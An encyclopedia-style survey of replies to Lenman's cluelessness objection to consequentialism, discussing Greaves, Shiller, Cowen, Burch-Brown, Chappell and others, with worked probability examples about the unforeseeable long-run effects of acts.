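# Replies to Lenman's cluelessness objection to consequentialism

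## Lenman's objection of 2000 and the older answer that effects fade

Consequentialism is the view that the moral status of an act depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, counts only well-being as good. According to objective consequentialism, the right act is the one whose actual consequences, through all time, are best. Expected-value consequentialism instead ranks acts by the value of their possible consequences, each weighted by its probability on the agent's evidence. Suppose a doctor treats a fatally ill patient with a drug that cures 999 patients in 1,000 and immediately kills the other, and this patient dies. The treatment was wrong on the objective version, because the patient would otherwise have lived a few more months, but it was right on the expected-value version.

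In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, that consequentialism fails because we know next to nothing about most of the effects of our acts. Some effects are foreseeable, meaning that our evidence ties them more to one act than to another. The rest, which are almost all of them, are unforeseeable. (Lenman calls the two kinds "visible" and "invisible".) The objection applies first to objective consequentialism, but Lenman thinks that retreating to expected value also fails, for separate reasons.

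An ethics handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly like this:

1. Identity-affecting acts, meaning acts that change which people later come to exist, typically have massive effects that nobody can trace. So do acts that lead to them.
2. Many of the most significant acts, such as killing someone or having a child, are identity-affecting, and a great many trivial acts lead to acts that are.
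3. So the foreseeable consequences of all these acts are a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
4. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
5. Hitler's starting the Holocaust was identity-affecting on a huge scale. So if objective consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
6. But we can tell. So objective consequentialism is false.

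Lenman's argument uses the Holocaust because we know it was wrong, so a theory that implies we don't know this must be mistaken. Without that example, a consequentialist could reply that many truths are hard to discover, and that the rightness of acts is perhaps one of them. A further worry is that nobody could use consequentialism to make decisions, but the argument doesn't need it. The argument does assume that ordinary acts change the far future a great deal, in ways we cannot follow.

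### How one conception changes the rest

Lenman's main illustration, which Derek Shiller reproduces in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2021), is set around 100 BC in what is now southern Germany. A bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except Angie, a pregnant woman he finds hiding in a house about to burn. On a compassionate whim, he orders his band to let her live. Suppose Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so sparing her, though it was the one decent thing Richard did that day, may have been the worst by objective standards.

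Angie need not have been anyone special to be Hitler's ancestor. The number of ancestral lines doubles with each generation back, so Shiller puts the lines of descent between Angie's generation and Hitler at roughly 2^100, or 10^30. Only a few hundred million people were alive at the time, so the lines must run through the same people many times over, and most people of that era with any twentieth-century descendants would have Hitler among them. The villagers whom Richard killed matter just as much, because if they had lived, they would have married and had children, and the exact chain of conceptions that led to Hitler would have been very unlikely.

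The doubling also runs forwards. If one child is born in place of another, none of that child's own children would otherwise have existed, and the children their other parent would have had with somebody else are never born. Shiller estimates that the number of people affected at least doubles, on average, with each generation. At that rate, a single substitution would affect a billion people within thirty generations, or roughly 750 years. Family lines cross well before then, which slows the growth, but people also change one another's lives in ways unrelated to descent, which speeds it up.

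Very small acts can start the process. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. Both people are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day and delay or hurry others by a few seconds, and some of those others will conceive a child that night. MacAskill and Mogensen, in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), point out that a typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and that a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of them fertilises the egg. Assuming one child per person per lifetime, they estimate that an act has probably altered a conception once it has disturbed 700,000 days of people's lives. That looks like a slip, since a life of eighty years lasts about 700,000 hours, and on their own assumption some 29,000 days would be enough. They add that even a slight disturbance to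 someone's day tends to affect the days that follow.

The new people's actions have significant effects. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures on which the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. A few hundred new people in place of others are enough to make it likely that somebody dies who would have lived, and about as likely that somebody lives who would have died.

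One might still doubt that different people would make the world better or worse. Perhaps a Germany without Hitler would have produced another dictator, and a replaced population would behave much as the original would have. Shiller rightly separates the premise that different people change the world's value from the claim about identities, because the biology gives that premise no support. The doubt hardly matters for small acts. Greaves needs only to assume that the value of everything one child does in a lifetime differs from the value of everything the other child would have done by more than the value of one safe road crossing, which seems undeniable. The Holocaust is a harder case, since the hidden effects would have to be capable of outweighing millions of murders.

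### Ripples and cancellation

Anyone who tries to pick the act that is actually best by comparing foreseeable effects has to assume that the hidden effects would not reverse the verdict. G. E. Moore saw the need for some such assumption in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and tentatively defended it. He suggested that, as time goes on, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose, until the choice leaves only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". J. J. C. Smart wrote less cautiously in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

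A ripple weakens because a fixed amount of energy spreads around an ever larger circle. The effects of changing who is conceived don't weaken in this way, because each substituted person affects the world as much as any other person would, and there are more of them in each generation. Moore may well have been right that later events depend on a great many circumstances besides our act, but a particular conception needs every circumstance it depends on to be just as it was. Shiller suspects that Moore, writing when people knew little about genetics, did not see how such effects could multiply.

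Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, grants that these effects are large but denies that they matter morally. He borrows David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. Flipping a switch is an insensitive cause, since it lights the lamp whatever the weather. Helping the old lady is a sensitive one. It leads to the birth of a certain Max only if countless other things also happen, so it is arbitrary to single out the help as "the" cause of Max. This is sensible as a remark about blame, but objective consequentialism compares whole futures and does not depend on identifying the cause of anything. If the future with Max in it is worse, the act that led to it was worse. One could define "consequence" narrowly enough to exclude such effects, for instance by holding that other people's free choices break the causal chain. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout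 raises the good objection that our reasons to relieve a famine do not seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

The other quick answer is that hidden effects are large but the good and bad ones cancel out. Dale Dorsey (2012) found this plausible in advance, though without evidence, and Greaves reads Tyler Cowen (2006) as relying on it for large acts. Greaves's reply comes from the theory of random walks. Let each hidden effect be worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the rest, and let S be the sum of n of them. The average value of S is 0, but the average value of S² is n, because each effect contributes 1 when squared and the products of different effects average 0. A typical S is therefore about √n away from zero, a distance that grows without limit as n increases.

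Consequentialists care about the total effect, S. People who expect cancellation are probably thinking of the average effect, S/n, which does shrink towards zero. Suppose an act's foreseeable benefit is worth 10 on this scale and a million hidden effects follow. The hidden effects then typically total around 1,000, in one direction or the other, so the probability that the act turns out better overall is about 50.4 per cent. Greaves concludes that we are never justified in having a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) much above 50 per cent that one act has better actual consequences than another.

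For small acts that seems right. But the typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of effects, which is a problem for the step about Hitler. If each hidden effect is worth a single life, it would take about 3.6 × 10^13 independent effects before their typical sum matched six million murders. That is some three hundred times the number of people who have ever lived. Lenman can still reach that sum by assuming a long enough future or larger individual effects, since one substituted child in a great many may grow up to be a dictator. Either way, the argument depends on more than the timing of conceptions.

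### Shiller's argument from chance

The fading answer has had one serious revival, by Shiller. Shiller accepts that Lenman makes a strong case if the world is deterministic, so that its present state and the laws of nature fix a single future. But if some events are matters of real chance, an act leaves open an enormous collection of possible futures, and we should ask how far that collection differs from the one the alternative act would have left open.

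If you put the three of diamonds on top of a pack and shuffle fairly, it has a one in fifty-two chance of ending up on top, the same as if it had started anywhere else. If the two thousand years between Richard and Hitler work like a shuffle, sparing Angie raised the chance of Hitler in particular, since he had to descend from her, but barely changed the chance of somebody very like him. Shiller measures such differences by what he calls a probability shift. He sorts the possible futures into kinds, takes the difference that the choice of act makes to the probability of each kind, adds up the sizes of the differences and halves the total. A coin toss that gives heads 60 per cent of the time has a shift of 0.1 compared with a fair toss. Shiller would count a shift of 0.02 in the probability of genocide in the next century as massive, but not one of 10^-20.

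The argument starts from a familiar statistical fact: large random samples from the same population closely resemble each other. Shiller then tries to show that the samples are large enough. Rating every second of a quintillion eighty-year lives from −2,000 to 2,000 gives about 10^31 possible totals of value. A pack of cards has about 10^67 orderings, so if each ordering led to a different future, one shuffle would supply some 10^36 futures for every level of value. Political and social differences, and the order in which they occur, add vastly more kinds of future, but the number of futures produced by chance remains larger. On Shiller's figures, one fifty-fifty event per person per month would produce enough futures in about four years.

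The argument may be weak in its reliance on real chance, though not in its numbers. Such chance has to belong to the basic laws of nature, and Shiller concedes that nobody knows whether any event is chancy in that sense. If determinism is true, the argument fails and Lenman's picture stands.

The other requirement is that the futures an act leaves open should be distributed as if someone had drawn them at random from all those open before, although the act and the laws of nature actually fix the set. Shiller argues that an act's effects become entangled with so many coincidences, and pass through so many later events with just as much power to redirect history, that no bias in one direction could last. Two coins can illustrate how a bias fades. One lands heads 98 per cent of the time and the other lands tails 98 per cent of the time. If you toss the first until it lands against its bias,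 then switch to the other and do the same, and so on, the probability that the hundredth toss lands heads is ½ + ½ × 0.96^100, or about 50.8 per cent, so the initial bias has almost disappeared. A lasting bias would also have to persist across very different histories, including some in which Rome's successors, or Christianity, never become important.

This argument is persuasive for an act like helping someone across a road, and Shiller allows that certain special acts are exceptions. But even for ordinary acts, it shows only that we have no grounds to expect a bias. Shiller defines "effectively random" in terms of the subjective probability of bias. That brings the argument close to a principle of indifference, which says we should give possibilities equal credence when the evidence doesn't favor any of them. Lenman rejects that principle.

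A small shift in probability may also not be negligible. On Shiller's illustrative scale, the best and worst futures lie about 10^31 points apart. Shifting 10^-20 of probability from the worst to the best therefore yields an expected gain of 10^11 points, which equals more than a year and a half of the best life anybody could have and easily outweighs a safe crossing. Perfectly random sampling, with samples as large as Shiller expects, would make the shift far smaller than this. But a slight systematic bias would not shrink as the samples grew, and the argument about coincidences does not rule out a bias large enough to shift the probability by 10^-20. Shiller set out to show only that the future is less sensitive to our acts than Lenman supposed, and did not claim to rescue consequentialism.

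Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that if the world is chancy, there is no fact about what would have followed from an act we did not perform. Suppose you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub. Had you gone to the pub, a coin tossed later that evening might have landed either way, so it is false that it would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. The same applies to every later conception of a child. Objective consequentialism compares the actual consequences of one act with those the other would have had, and on this view that comparison cannot be made. Hájek proposes that consequentialists instead rank acts by the value of their possible consequences weighted by objective chances, which are much steadier than outcomes, and cites Shiller in support. A consequentialist who accepts this proposal can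 still hold that effects fade, but has to give up the criterion of rightness that Lenman attacked.

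## Cowen (2006) on large benefits and Burch-Brown (2014) on patterns of action

Consequentialists may reply that because hidden effects are unknown, they favour neither act, and foreseeable effects should decide. Lenman answers with a case in which the Allies must choose between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One is probably much better than the other, and the future of civilisation may depend on the choice, but nobody has any military reason to prefer either. The only known difference is that a landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog gives the generals at best an "extremely weak" reason to choose beach B. He thinks the same of ordinary foreseeable benefits, even saving a life, because they are "a drop in the ocean" of an act's consequences.

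Richard Yetter Chappell, in a post also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that the strength of a reason depends on the size of the benefit it concerns, not on how much else is at stake. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout contains a similar reply, that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. Suppose the better beach would save 100,000 more lives than the worse one, and each beach is equally likely to be the better. The unknown difference then adds 50,000 lives to the expected value of each landing, so the expected value of landing at beach B is higher by exactly one dog's leg, as it would be if ten million lives were at stake.

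Chappell suspects that Lenman measures the strength of a reason for an act by how likely it is to make that act the best one available. The philosopher Frank Jackson's work on risky choices shows why this is a poor measure. Suppose a doctor must choose among three drugs. One will certainly relieve the patient's illness in part. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The partial remedy has no chance of being the best option, yet the doctor should obviously prescribe it.

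The intuition about the dog still has some appeal, perhaps because the dog's claim is so easy to outweigh. If the generals came to think beach A had a 50.001 per cent chance of being the better one, landing there would be worth two lives on the figures above, and they should do so and let the dog suffer. The dog's suffering decides the matter only while the odds are exactly even, and Lenman disputes that ignorance entitles us to treat them as even.

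### Large and small benefits

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), traces the intuition to what he calls the Principle of Roughness. When two options differ in complex ways and we judge them roughly equal, a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. Someone who can't rank either Beethoven or Mozart above the other doesn't have to rank Beethoven higher after the discovery of a two-minute bagatelle by him, though fifty new symphonies as good as the Fifth could justify doing so. Cowen doesn't argue for the principle and only observes that many people find it plausible. But he thinks that if it explains the intuition about the dog, it shows only that a benefit must be large to settle a choice, which doesn't refute consequentialism.

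The principle fits the composers better than the beaches. We know a good deal about Beethoven and Mozart, who have different strengths, whereas the generals know nothing that distinguishes the beaches except the dog. They are more like someone choosing between two tickets in the same lottery, one of which has a pound coin taped to it. The prize may be millions, but the coin is still a good reason to take that ticket. If the generals had strong but conflicting military reasons for each beach, the comparison might well be rough, but Lenman stipulated that they have none.

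Cowen then varies the case so that landing at one beach would kill a hundred innocent civilians, or a thousand, and these deaths would not affect the outcome of the war. The generals should obviously choose the other beach, though they still have no idea which landing would defeat Hitler. This is awkward for anyone who measures a reason by its share of the stakes, because a hundred lives are also tiny compared with the future of civilisation. The case does less to vindicate consequentialism, because a theory with a duty not to kill innocent people gives the same verdict without any forecast. Consequentialists need to explain why a hundred known deaths still count when the hidden effects are so much larger.

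Cowen's smallpox example comes closest to explaining why large benefits should still guide us when the distant future is uncertain. A bioterror attack has infected a million children, and there are two experimental remedies. Each will cure between 300,000 and 600,000 of them, and we have slight reason to think one is likely to cure more than the other. We should use that one. If instead either remedy may cure anywhere from none of the children to all of them, we are much less certain of the outcome, but we have the same reason to use the more promising remedy. Cowen thinks uncertainty about the distant future works the same way. The future is open to a radical "remixing" whether or not we cure the children, but curing them is a definite gain.

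In both versions we know at least a little about the main thing at stake. Cowen regards the generals' total ignorance as a special case, and he adds a possible windstorm to show how a little knowledge can guide their choice. Suppose beach A would be better in a storm, storms are rare in France at that time of year, and nobody can say which beach is better without one. The generals should then land at A. If the chance of a storm is 1 per cent and choosing the better beach would save 100,000 lives, the expected gain is a thousand lives.

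He holds that we nearly always have some such scrap of information. People who say they have "no idea" whether a policy will work would still accept bets on it at some odds and refuse them at others, and the odds would be exactly even only by coincidence. Even where we can't assign probabilities, there are degrees of ignorance. Someone may have "no idea" about either their birthday surprise or life on other planets, but they know much more about the birthday.

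This helps less than Cowen supposes. On the same figures, a 1 per cent chance of a storm would justify landing at A even if that killed five hundred civilians. If we have scraps of information about the far future, where the stakes are vastly greater, that information will usually determine what we ought to do, and the lives in front of us will seldom affect the decision. A weather forecast is also evidence about the next few days, whereas Lenman's hidden effects develop over centuries through changes in who is conceived, and it is much harder to name anything comparable to the windstorm there.

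Cowen's best candidate is a suicide bomber trying to set off a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber saves millions of lives. It also changes who is born later, and one of those people may be another Hitler. Cowen argues that stopping the bomber still improves the long-run outlook, because an explosion could lead to more attacks, panic and perhaps a general collapse, with no comparable prospect of good. Readers who find Manhattan too small can imagine the loss of the whole United States, or of 99.9999 per cent of the intelligent life in the universe. These cases are convincing partly because such losses have predictable effects on the far future. If almost all intelligent life disappears, there will probably be much less of it for a very long time. A large benefit without any predictable long-run effect would not have this advantage.

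Cowen has another argument for stopping the bomber, which doesn't require forecasting the distant future. There is some chance that humanity has only a short future, perhaps because an asteroid is on its way. In that case, few hidden effects will have time to develop, and stopping the bomber is clearly better. Cowen says this possibility should decide the matter if everything else is impossible to estimate. Whether it does depends on what "impossible to estimate" means. If the hidden effects of a long future have an expected value of zero, stopping the bomber is already better, and the appeal to a short future is unnecessary. If they have no expected value at all, adding a small definite gain to an undefined quantity gives another undefined quantity, and we need a further rule that lets us ignore what we can't estimate. The argument also works just as well for small benefits, such as sparing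 a dog a broken leg, because they too would be clear gains if humanity's future were short.

Cowen draws on these cases to arrive at "big event consequentialism", the view that we should pursue good consequences but pay special attention to very good and very bad ones, such as preventing the use of nuclear weapons, curing smallpox or reducing global poverty. We should give less weight to small events, such as the dog's leg or an extra $20 for American families. There is no sharp line between the two. Cowen recognises that lifting one person out of poverty a billion times does as much good as lifting a billion people out at once. But he replies that we often face a single choice in isolation, when the other small benefits are not on offer. He adds that some goods have lexical priority over others, meaning that no number of the lesser goods adds up to the greater one. For example, perhaps no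 number of dogs' broken legs is as bad as the loss of a civilisation.

Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), worries that larger acts will tend to have correspondingly larger hidden effects, in which case large benefits stand out no better than small ones. This is plausible for a war or a population policy, but less clear for effects that come from changing who is conceived. If helping someone across a road eventually changes the identity of nearly everybody, stopping a bomb can't change many more.

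Greaves seems to be mistaken in reading Cowen as relying on cancellation, a reading Friederich repeats. Cowen writes that "we cannot count on all or even most perturbations to cancel out". He rejects Tolstoy's suggestion that great men made no difference to history, because without Hitler, Lenin and Mao the world would probably have taken a very different path. His point about smallpox is that we are equally uncertain whichever act we choose. That can be true even if the actual hidden effects are enormous and lopsided. Greaves herself holds a similar view.

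But if every act remixes the future equally, small benefits also keep their full weight. Cowen says that greater uncertainty may mean a benefit has to be larger to settle a choice, but his only ground for this is the Principle of Roughness. Lexical priority can't be a second ground, because civilisation would outrank dogs' legs even if we knew the whole future.

Cowen also accepts some strange results. The rule of law limits the harm that one madman can do, so it matters less who is born, and he infers that small benefits count for more in a constitutional democracy than under a dictatorship. They should also have counted for more in Greenland than in central Europe before international travel was common. But surely a broken leg is equally bad for a dog in either place. Lenman had raised a similar difficulty for consequentialists, that if reasons weaken as hidden effects grow, we might have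 stronger reasons for some trivial acts than for important ones. Chappell replies that hidden effects should not weaken our reasons at all. Large benefits deserve more attention because they are larger, and uncertainty gives us no additional reason to favour them.

### From single acts to strategies

Cowen compares choosing a policy to betting on a slightly crooked roulette wheel. We should back the favoured number, though it will usually lose. Samuel Elgin, in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015), calculated how poor such a bet can be. In his example, the foreseeable consequences of one act are 10 utiles, or units of well-being, better than those of another, and each act also has 1,000 unforeseen consequences that are as likely to be good as bad. The act with the worse foreseeable consequences turns out better more than 40 per cent of the time, and, as with the random walk,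 this figure approaches 50 per cent as unforeseen consequences are added. Elgin concludes that following foreseeable consequences is "barely more reliably good than acting completely at random".

That result applies to a single choice, and repetition changes it a great deal. If each unforeseen consequence is worth one utile, the hidden difference between the two acts has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 45 utiles. Someone who makes a hundred such choices independently, and always picks the act with the better foreseeable consequences, gains 1,000 utiles on average, with a standard deviation of about 450. The probability of a net gain is about 99 per cent.

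Burch-Brown uses this kind of reasoning against Lenman. She argues that although we may know very little about the distant consequences of a single act, we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we should recommend strategies based on those patterns. A strategy, which is roughly what Lenman calls a policy, may involve trying to maximise expected value each time, following a rule, or developing a character trait. People don't have to adopt a strategy consciously or for the sake of good results. For example, a consequentialist can recommend being affectionate out of love for a friend, even though someone who acts this way isn't aiming at the general good. Cowen notes that John Stuart Mill made a related point in the nineteenth century, that the effects of rules are easier to predict than those of detailed individual policies.

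The argument draws on two theorems. According to the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from one probability distribution approaches the distribution's mean as the number of draws grows. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, even if the separate influences do not. (Both theorems have exceptions for distributions in which extreme values are too common.) So if a type of act does good on average, a long enough series of such acts will almost certainly do good overall.

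Suppose, for example, that each act saves one life and also has normally distributed hidden effects, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. Then n independent acts save n lives, and their combined hidden effects have a standard deviation of 1,000√n lives. The ratio of the benefit to this standard deviation is √n/1,000, which grows with n. The last column of the table instead assumes that the hidden effects cause an average loss of two lives per act.

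| Number of acts | Lives saved directly | Standard deviation of hidden effects | Chance of doing good overall, hidden mean 0 | Chance of doing good overall, hidden mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 50.04% | 49.96% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 84% | 16% |
| 4 million | 4 million | 2 million | 98% | 2% |
| 9 million | 9 million | 3 million | 99.9% | 0.1% |

When the unforeseeable effects have a mean of zero, the square-root growth that stops them from cancelling out for one act works in favour of a long series. This bears on another of Lenman's complaints. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he thinks that deciding by expected value could be justified only if it actually produces the best results, and that we are too clueless to know whether it does. The table shows how it could produce better results even though a single act is only slightly more likely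 than a coin toss to turn out well. But this is nearly certain only for large groups of people over long periods. A person who saves ten lives in this way has only a 50.13 per cent chance of doing good overall.

With numbers like these, spreading effort over many independent acts is more reliable than concentrating it in one. If hidden effects grow in proportion to the size of an act, as Burch-Brown fears, then one act that saves a million lives has hidden effects with a standard deviation of a billion. It does good overall with a probability of 50.04 per cent, the same as an act that saves one life. A million independent acts that each save one life have an 84 per cent chance of doing good overall. The expected benefit is the same, but anyone who wants reliable results should prefer the small acts, which is nearly the opposite of Cowen's advice.

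Burch-Brown points to the literature on expectation effects as a guide to which strategies to favour. These effects are the benefits people get from being able to rely on how others will act. She also suggests that her conclusions might support Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow's 2004 "stabilization wedges" proposal for climate change, which divides the task of holding down emissions among several existing technologies.

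All this assumes, as Burch-Brown acknowledges, that we can sensibly treat the events as having an underlying probability distribution. We can do so with dice and the climate, because although nobody can predict a particular throw, or the weather on a particular day next year, sixes come up about a sixth of the time and summers are warmer than winters. She suggests that such order appears when the small influences on an outcome are numerous and independent, or when the connections between them cancel out, but admits that it is hard to say precisely when this happens. We have also seen how countless throws of dice landed, whereas nobody has seen the full consequences of even one act, let alone those of its alternative.

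The hidden effects of the acts must also be independent, which is a demanding condition. If the effects of any two acts in the series had a correlation of just 0.0001, the chance of doing good overall would never rise above about 54 per cent, however many acts there were. A slight common influence could produce such a correlation, for instance if all the acts did a little to strengthen the same government. Other kinds of dependence would raise that chance. For example, all the acts affect the same future, and once the first few have thoroughly reshuffled who is born, later ones may add hardly any further spread to the possible outcomes.

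The mean hidden effect matters most. If hidden effects result in two deaths per act on average, repetition makes harm nearly certain, although a single act looks almost the same as before. An observer would need to know the complete hidden effects of about a million acts to tell a mean of −2 from zero with reasonable confidence. The problem remains even if we think means of +2 and −2 are equally likely. The expected hidden effect of each act is then zero, and its expected benefit is still one life saved, but four million such acts have only about a 51 per cent chance of doing good overall.

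## Greaves (2016) and Yim (2019) on expected value and symmetry

Burch-Brown's strategies work only if hidden effects do no harm on average, and nobody can observe that average. Greaves argues that we don't need to. A hidden effect matters to a choice only if it is more likely to follow from one act than from the other. If we have no more reason to expect it from one act than from the other, we can ignore it when comparing them.

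Suppose you can save a stranger's life or do nothing. Either way, there is a one-in-a-million chance that your choice, by changing who is later conceived, leads to a dictator who kills ten million people. The expected loss from that risk is 1/1,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 10 lives. Saving the stranger has an expected value of 1 − 10 = −9 lives and doing nothing has an expected value of −10, so saving is better by one life. The difference would still be one life if the chance were one in a thousand, or unknown, provided it was the same for both acts. Fred Feldman objected in 2006 that expected values are even harder to know than actual ones, because we would have to estimate the total for each act. Greaves replies that we need to know only the difference between the two acts' expected values.

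The two risks have to be very nearly equal. If saving the stranger raised the chance of the dictator from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, the extra risk would add two expected deaths, and doing nothing would be better. The same is true of any extra risk above one in ten million. For a catastrophe that killed eight billion people, the threshold would be one in eight billion. No study could detect a difference that small, so any argument that the risks are equal has to come from reasoning about our ignorance.

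### Lenman's objections to equal probabilities

Lenman replies that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities that the evidence supports equally. He rejects the principle because we can often divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Greaves gives the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf, when you know only that each cover has a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the book is red, so the principle seems to require a credence of ½ that it is red. But you also have no evidence favouring any colour over another, so if there are ten possible colours, the principle seems to require a credence of 1/10 instead.

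Perhaps neither way of dividing the colours is natural, and the principle doesn't apply to the book. The principle is harder to defend for quantities. Suppose a car took between one and two hours to travel 60 miles. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that the journey took less than an hour and a half is ½. But the car's average speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and a journey of less than an hour and a half means a speed above 40. If every speed is equally likely, the probability is ⅔. Speed is as natural a measure as time, and problems like this have led many philosophers to abandon the principle altogether.

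Greaves thinks that rejecting the principle of indifference entirely gives up too much. The paradoxes show that the unrestricted principle is false, but a restricted version may still be true. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, and not whether the coin is fair, any credence in heads other than ½ seems arbitrary. Her other example is that medical researchers often start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possible results alike before there are any data. She argues that someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

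The medical example is less helpful than the coin, because data soon outweigh the starting assumption. If 70 of 100 patients recover, someone with a flat prior would put the next patient's chance of recovery at 69.6 per cent. Someone who began as if they had already seen ten patients, only one of whom recovered, would still put it at 64.5 per cent. We will never have such data about the hidden effects of our acts, so our estimates of those effects depend entirely on the starting assumption.

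Greaves's best argument is that any story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century has a precise and equally plausible counterpart in which refusing to help does. She thinks it is intuitively clear that we should give the two stories equal credence, though she admits that nobody has yet worked out how to state the restricted principle behind this judgment.

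The paradox of the book covers doesn't carry over to the old lady. It arose because the probability of red depended on how we divided the colours, whereas here we only want to know whether a dictator is more probable after one act than after the other. Different ways of dividing up the possible futures may give a dictator a probability of one in a million or one in ten. But the probability will be the same for both acts as long as we divide the futures in the same way for each and nothing in our evidence distinguishes the acts.

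Chappell doubts that consequentialists need a principle like Greaves's. If someone says that the child you save may be an ancestor of another Hitler, he would reply that this is no reason against saving the child unless doing so makes another Hitler more likely. This reply makes it reasonable to ignore the hidden effects, but it doesn't answer a person who is 90 per cent confident, for no reason, that helping old ladies produces dictators and refusing to help them doesn't. Greaves's principle implies that this person is irrational, and Chappell acknowledges that hers is the stronger reply.

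Lenman also objects that an expected value of zero that reflects total ignorance differs from one that reflects knowledge that nothing important will follow. He calls it "a sophistry" to treat them as parallel. Chappell agrees that they differ but thinks the difference should affect our feelings and not our choice. When the hidden stakes are enormous, we should feel far more anguish and strongly wish we knew more.

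The difference can also affect what we do when we can find out more. Suppose one of two acts will lead to ten million more deaths than the other, and each is equally likely to be the worse one. Learning which is worse would save five million lives in expectation, so it would be worth an enormous effort. If we knew that neither act had hidden effects, inquiry would be worth nothing. But when no inquiry is possible, as with the old lady, the size of the stakes doesn't favour either act. Chappell's answer seems right, as long as the expected value is zero.

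### Conflicting evidence about the long run

For many important decisions, Greaves thinks, it isn't. She calls cases like the old lady "simple cluelessness", because every story about one act's hidden effects has an equally plausible counterpart for the other. A choice between acts A and B involves "complex cluelessness" if it meets three conditions:

1. We have some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than B's.
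2. We have some reasons to think that B's would systematically tend to be substantially better than A's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, the standard estimate of the charity's cost-effectiveness counted only the deaths it prevents among children under five. But a child who survives for another sixty years adds one person to the population for that time and may go on to have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have. If the overall result is a larger population, whether that is good or bad depends on whether the world has too many people or too few, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. She also cites Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services,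 governments may do less to provide them and citizens may demand less of their governments.

Symmetry does not help here, because the competing arguments rely on different evidence and different mechanisms. For example, it would be a coincidence if the argument that more people would exhaust scarce resources had exactly the same weight as the argument that more people would produce more inventions. By contrast, if moving your hand to the left might set off a hurricane, keeping it still might do so by the same sort of mechanism. There is also no plausible rule that we must be 50 per cent confident of a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

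Greaves explores the idea that in these cases a rational person has imprecise credences, a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. For example, suppose that saving a child is worth one life directly, and that the knock-on effects cost four lives if the world is overpopulated and gain four if it isn't. If the probability of overpopulation is q, the expected value of saving the child is 1 − 4q + 4(1 − q) = 5 − 8q. Two probability functions might give these results:

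| Probability of overpopulation | Direct benefit | Expected knock-on effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −2.4 | −1.4 |

If both functions belong to the set, saving the child is better than doing nothing on one and worse on the other, so neither act ranks above the other. They aren't tied either. A small improvement to one option would break a tie, but even doubling the direct benefit only changes the totals to 3.6 and −0.4, which still have opposite signs. Comparisons behave this way under Cowen's Principle of Roughness, which fits a choice like this much better than it fit Lenman's beach example.

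Greaves considers several rules for choosing when the functions disagree. On the most liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every function, so you may either donate or keep your money. Your position would then be much like that of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay when it could have picked either one. A more restrictive rule forbids any act that some alternative beats on even one function, so both donating and keeping your money are wrong. Greaves prefers to say that it is indeterminate which acts are permissible, because this best explains why people find such decisions so uncomfortable.

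Greaves is tentative about all of this and allows that the right response may be to settle on one probability. With a probability of 0.5 in the example, the knock-on effects cancel and saving the child is worth exactly one life. She also notices that choosing a degree course, having a child or giving up caffeine can meet the same three conditions, yet most people make these decisions without much distress. Either donors worry too much, or the three conditions don't capture what is troubling about their situation.

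### Are ordinary acts ever simple cases?

Greaves's defence of everyday benevolence depends on some cases being simple. In a four-page discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. The old lady, for example, may tell her grandchildren about the kindness she received to encourage them to help others. They may then become more charitable adults, with more sympathy for effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Greaves herself treats that movement's donations as complex cases. Yim expects further research to show that most acts affecting other people have systematic effects like these, and that at least one effect in the chain will probably be complex.

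This chain is speculative, but it breaks the symmetry, because if you refuse to help the old lady, she has no kindness to tell her grandchildren about. Even an unlikely chain can matter. Suppose £4,000 spent on bednets saves one child, and there is one chance in a thousand that your help leads a grandchild to give an extra pound. With the totals in the table, and counting a life as sixty years, the expected result ranges from a loss of about 11 minutes of life to a gain of about 20. Being helped across a road may well be worth less than that.

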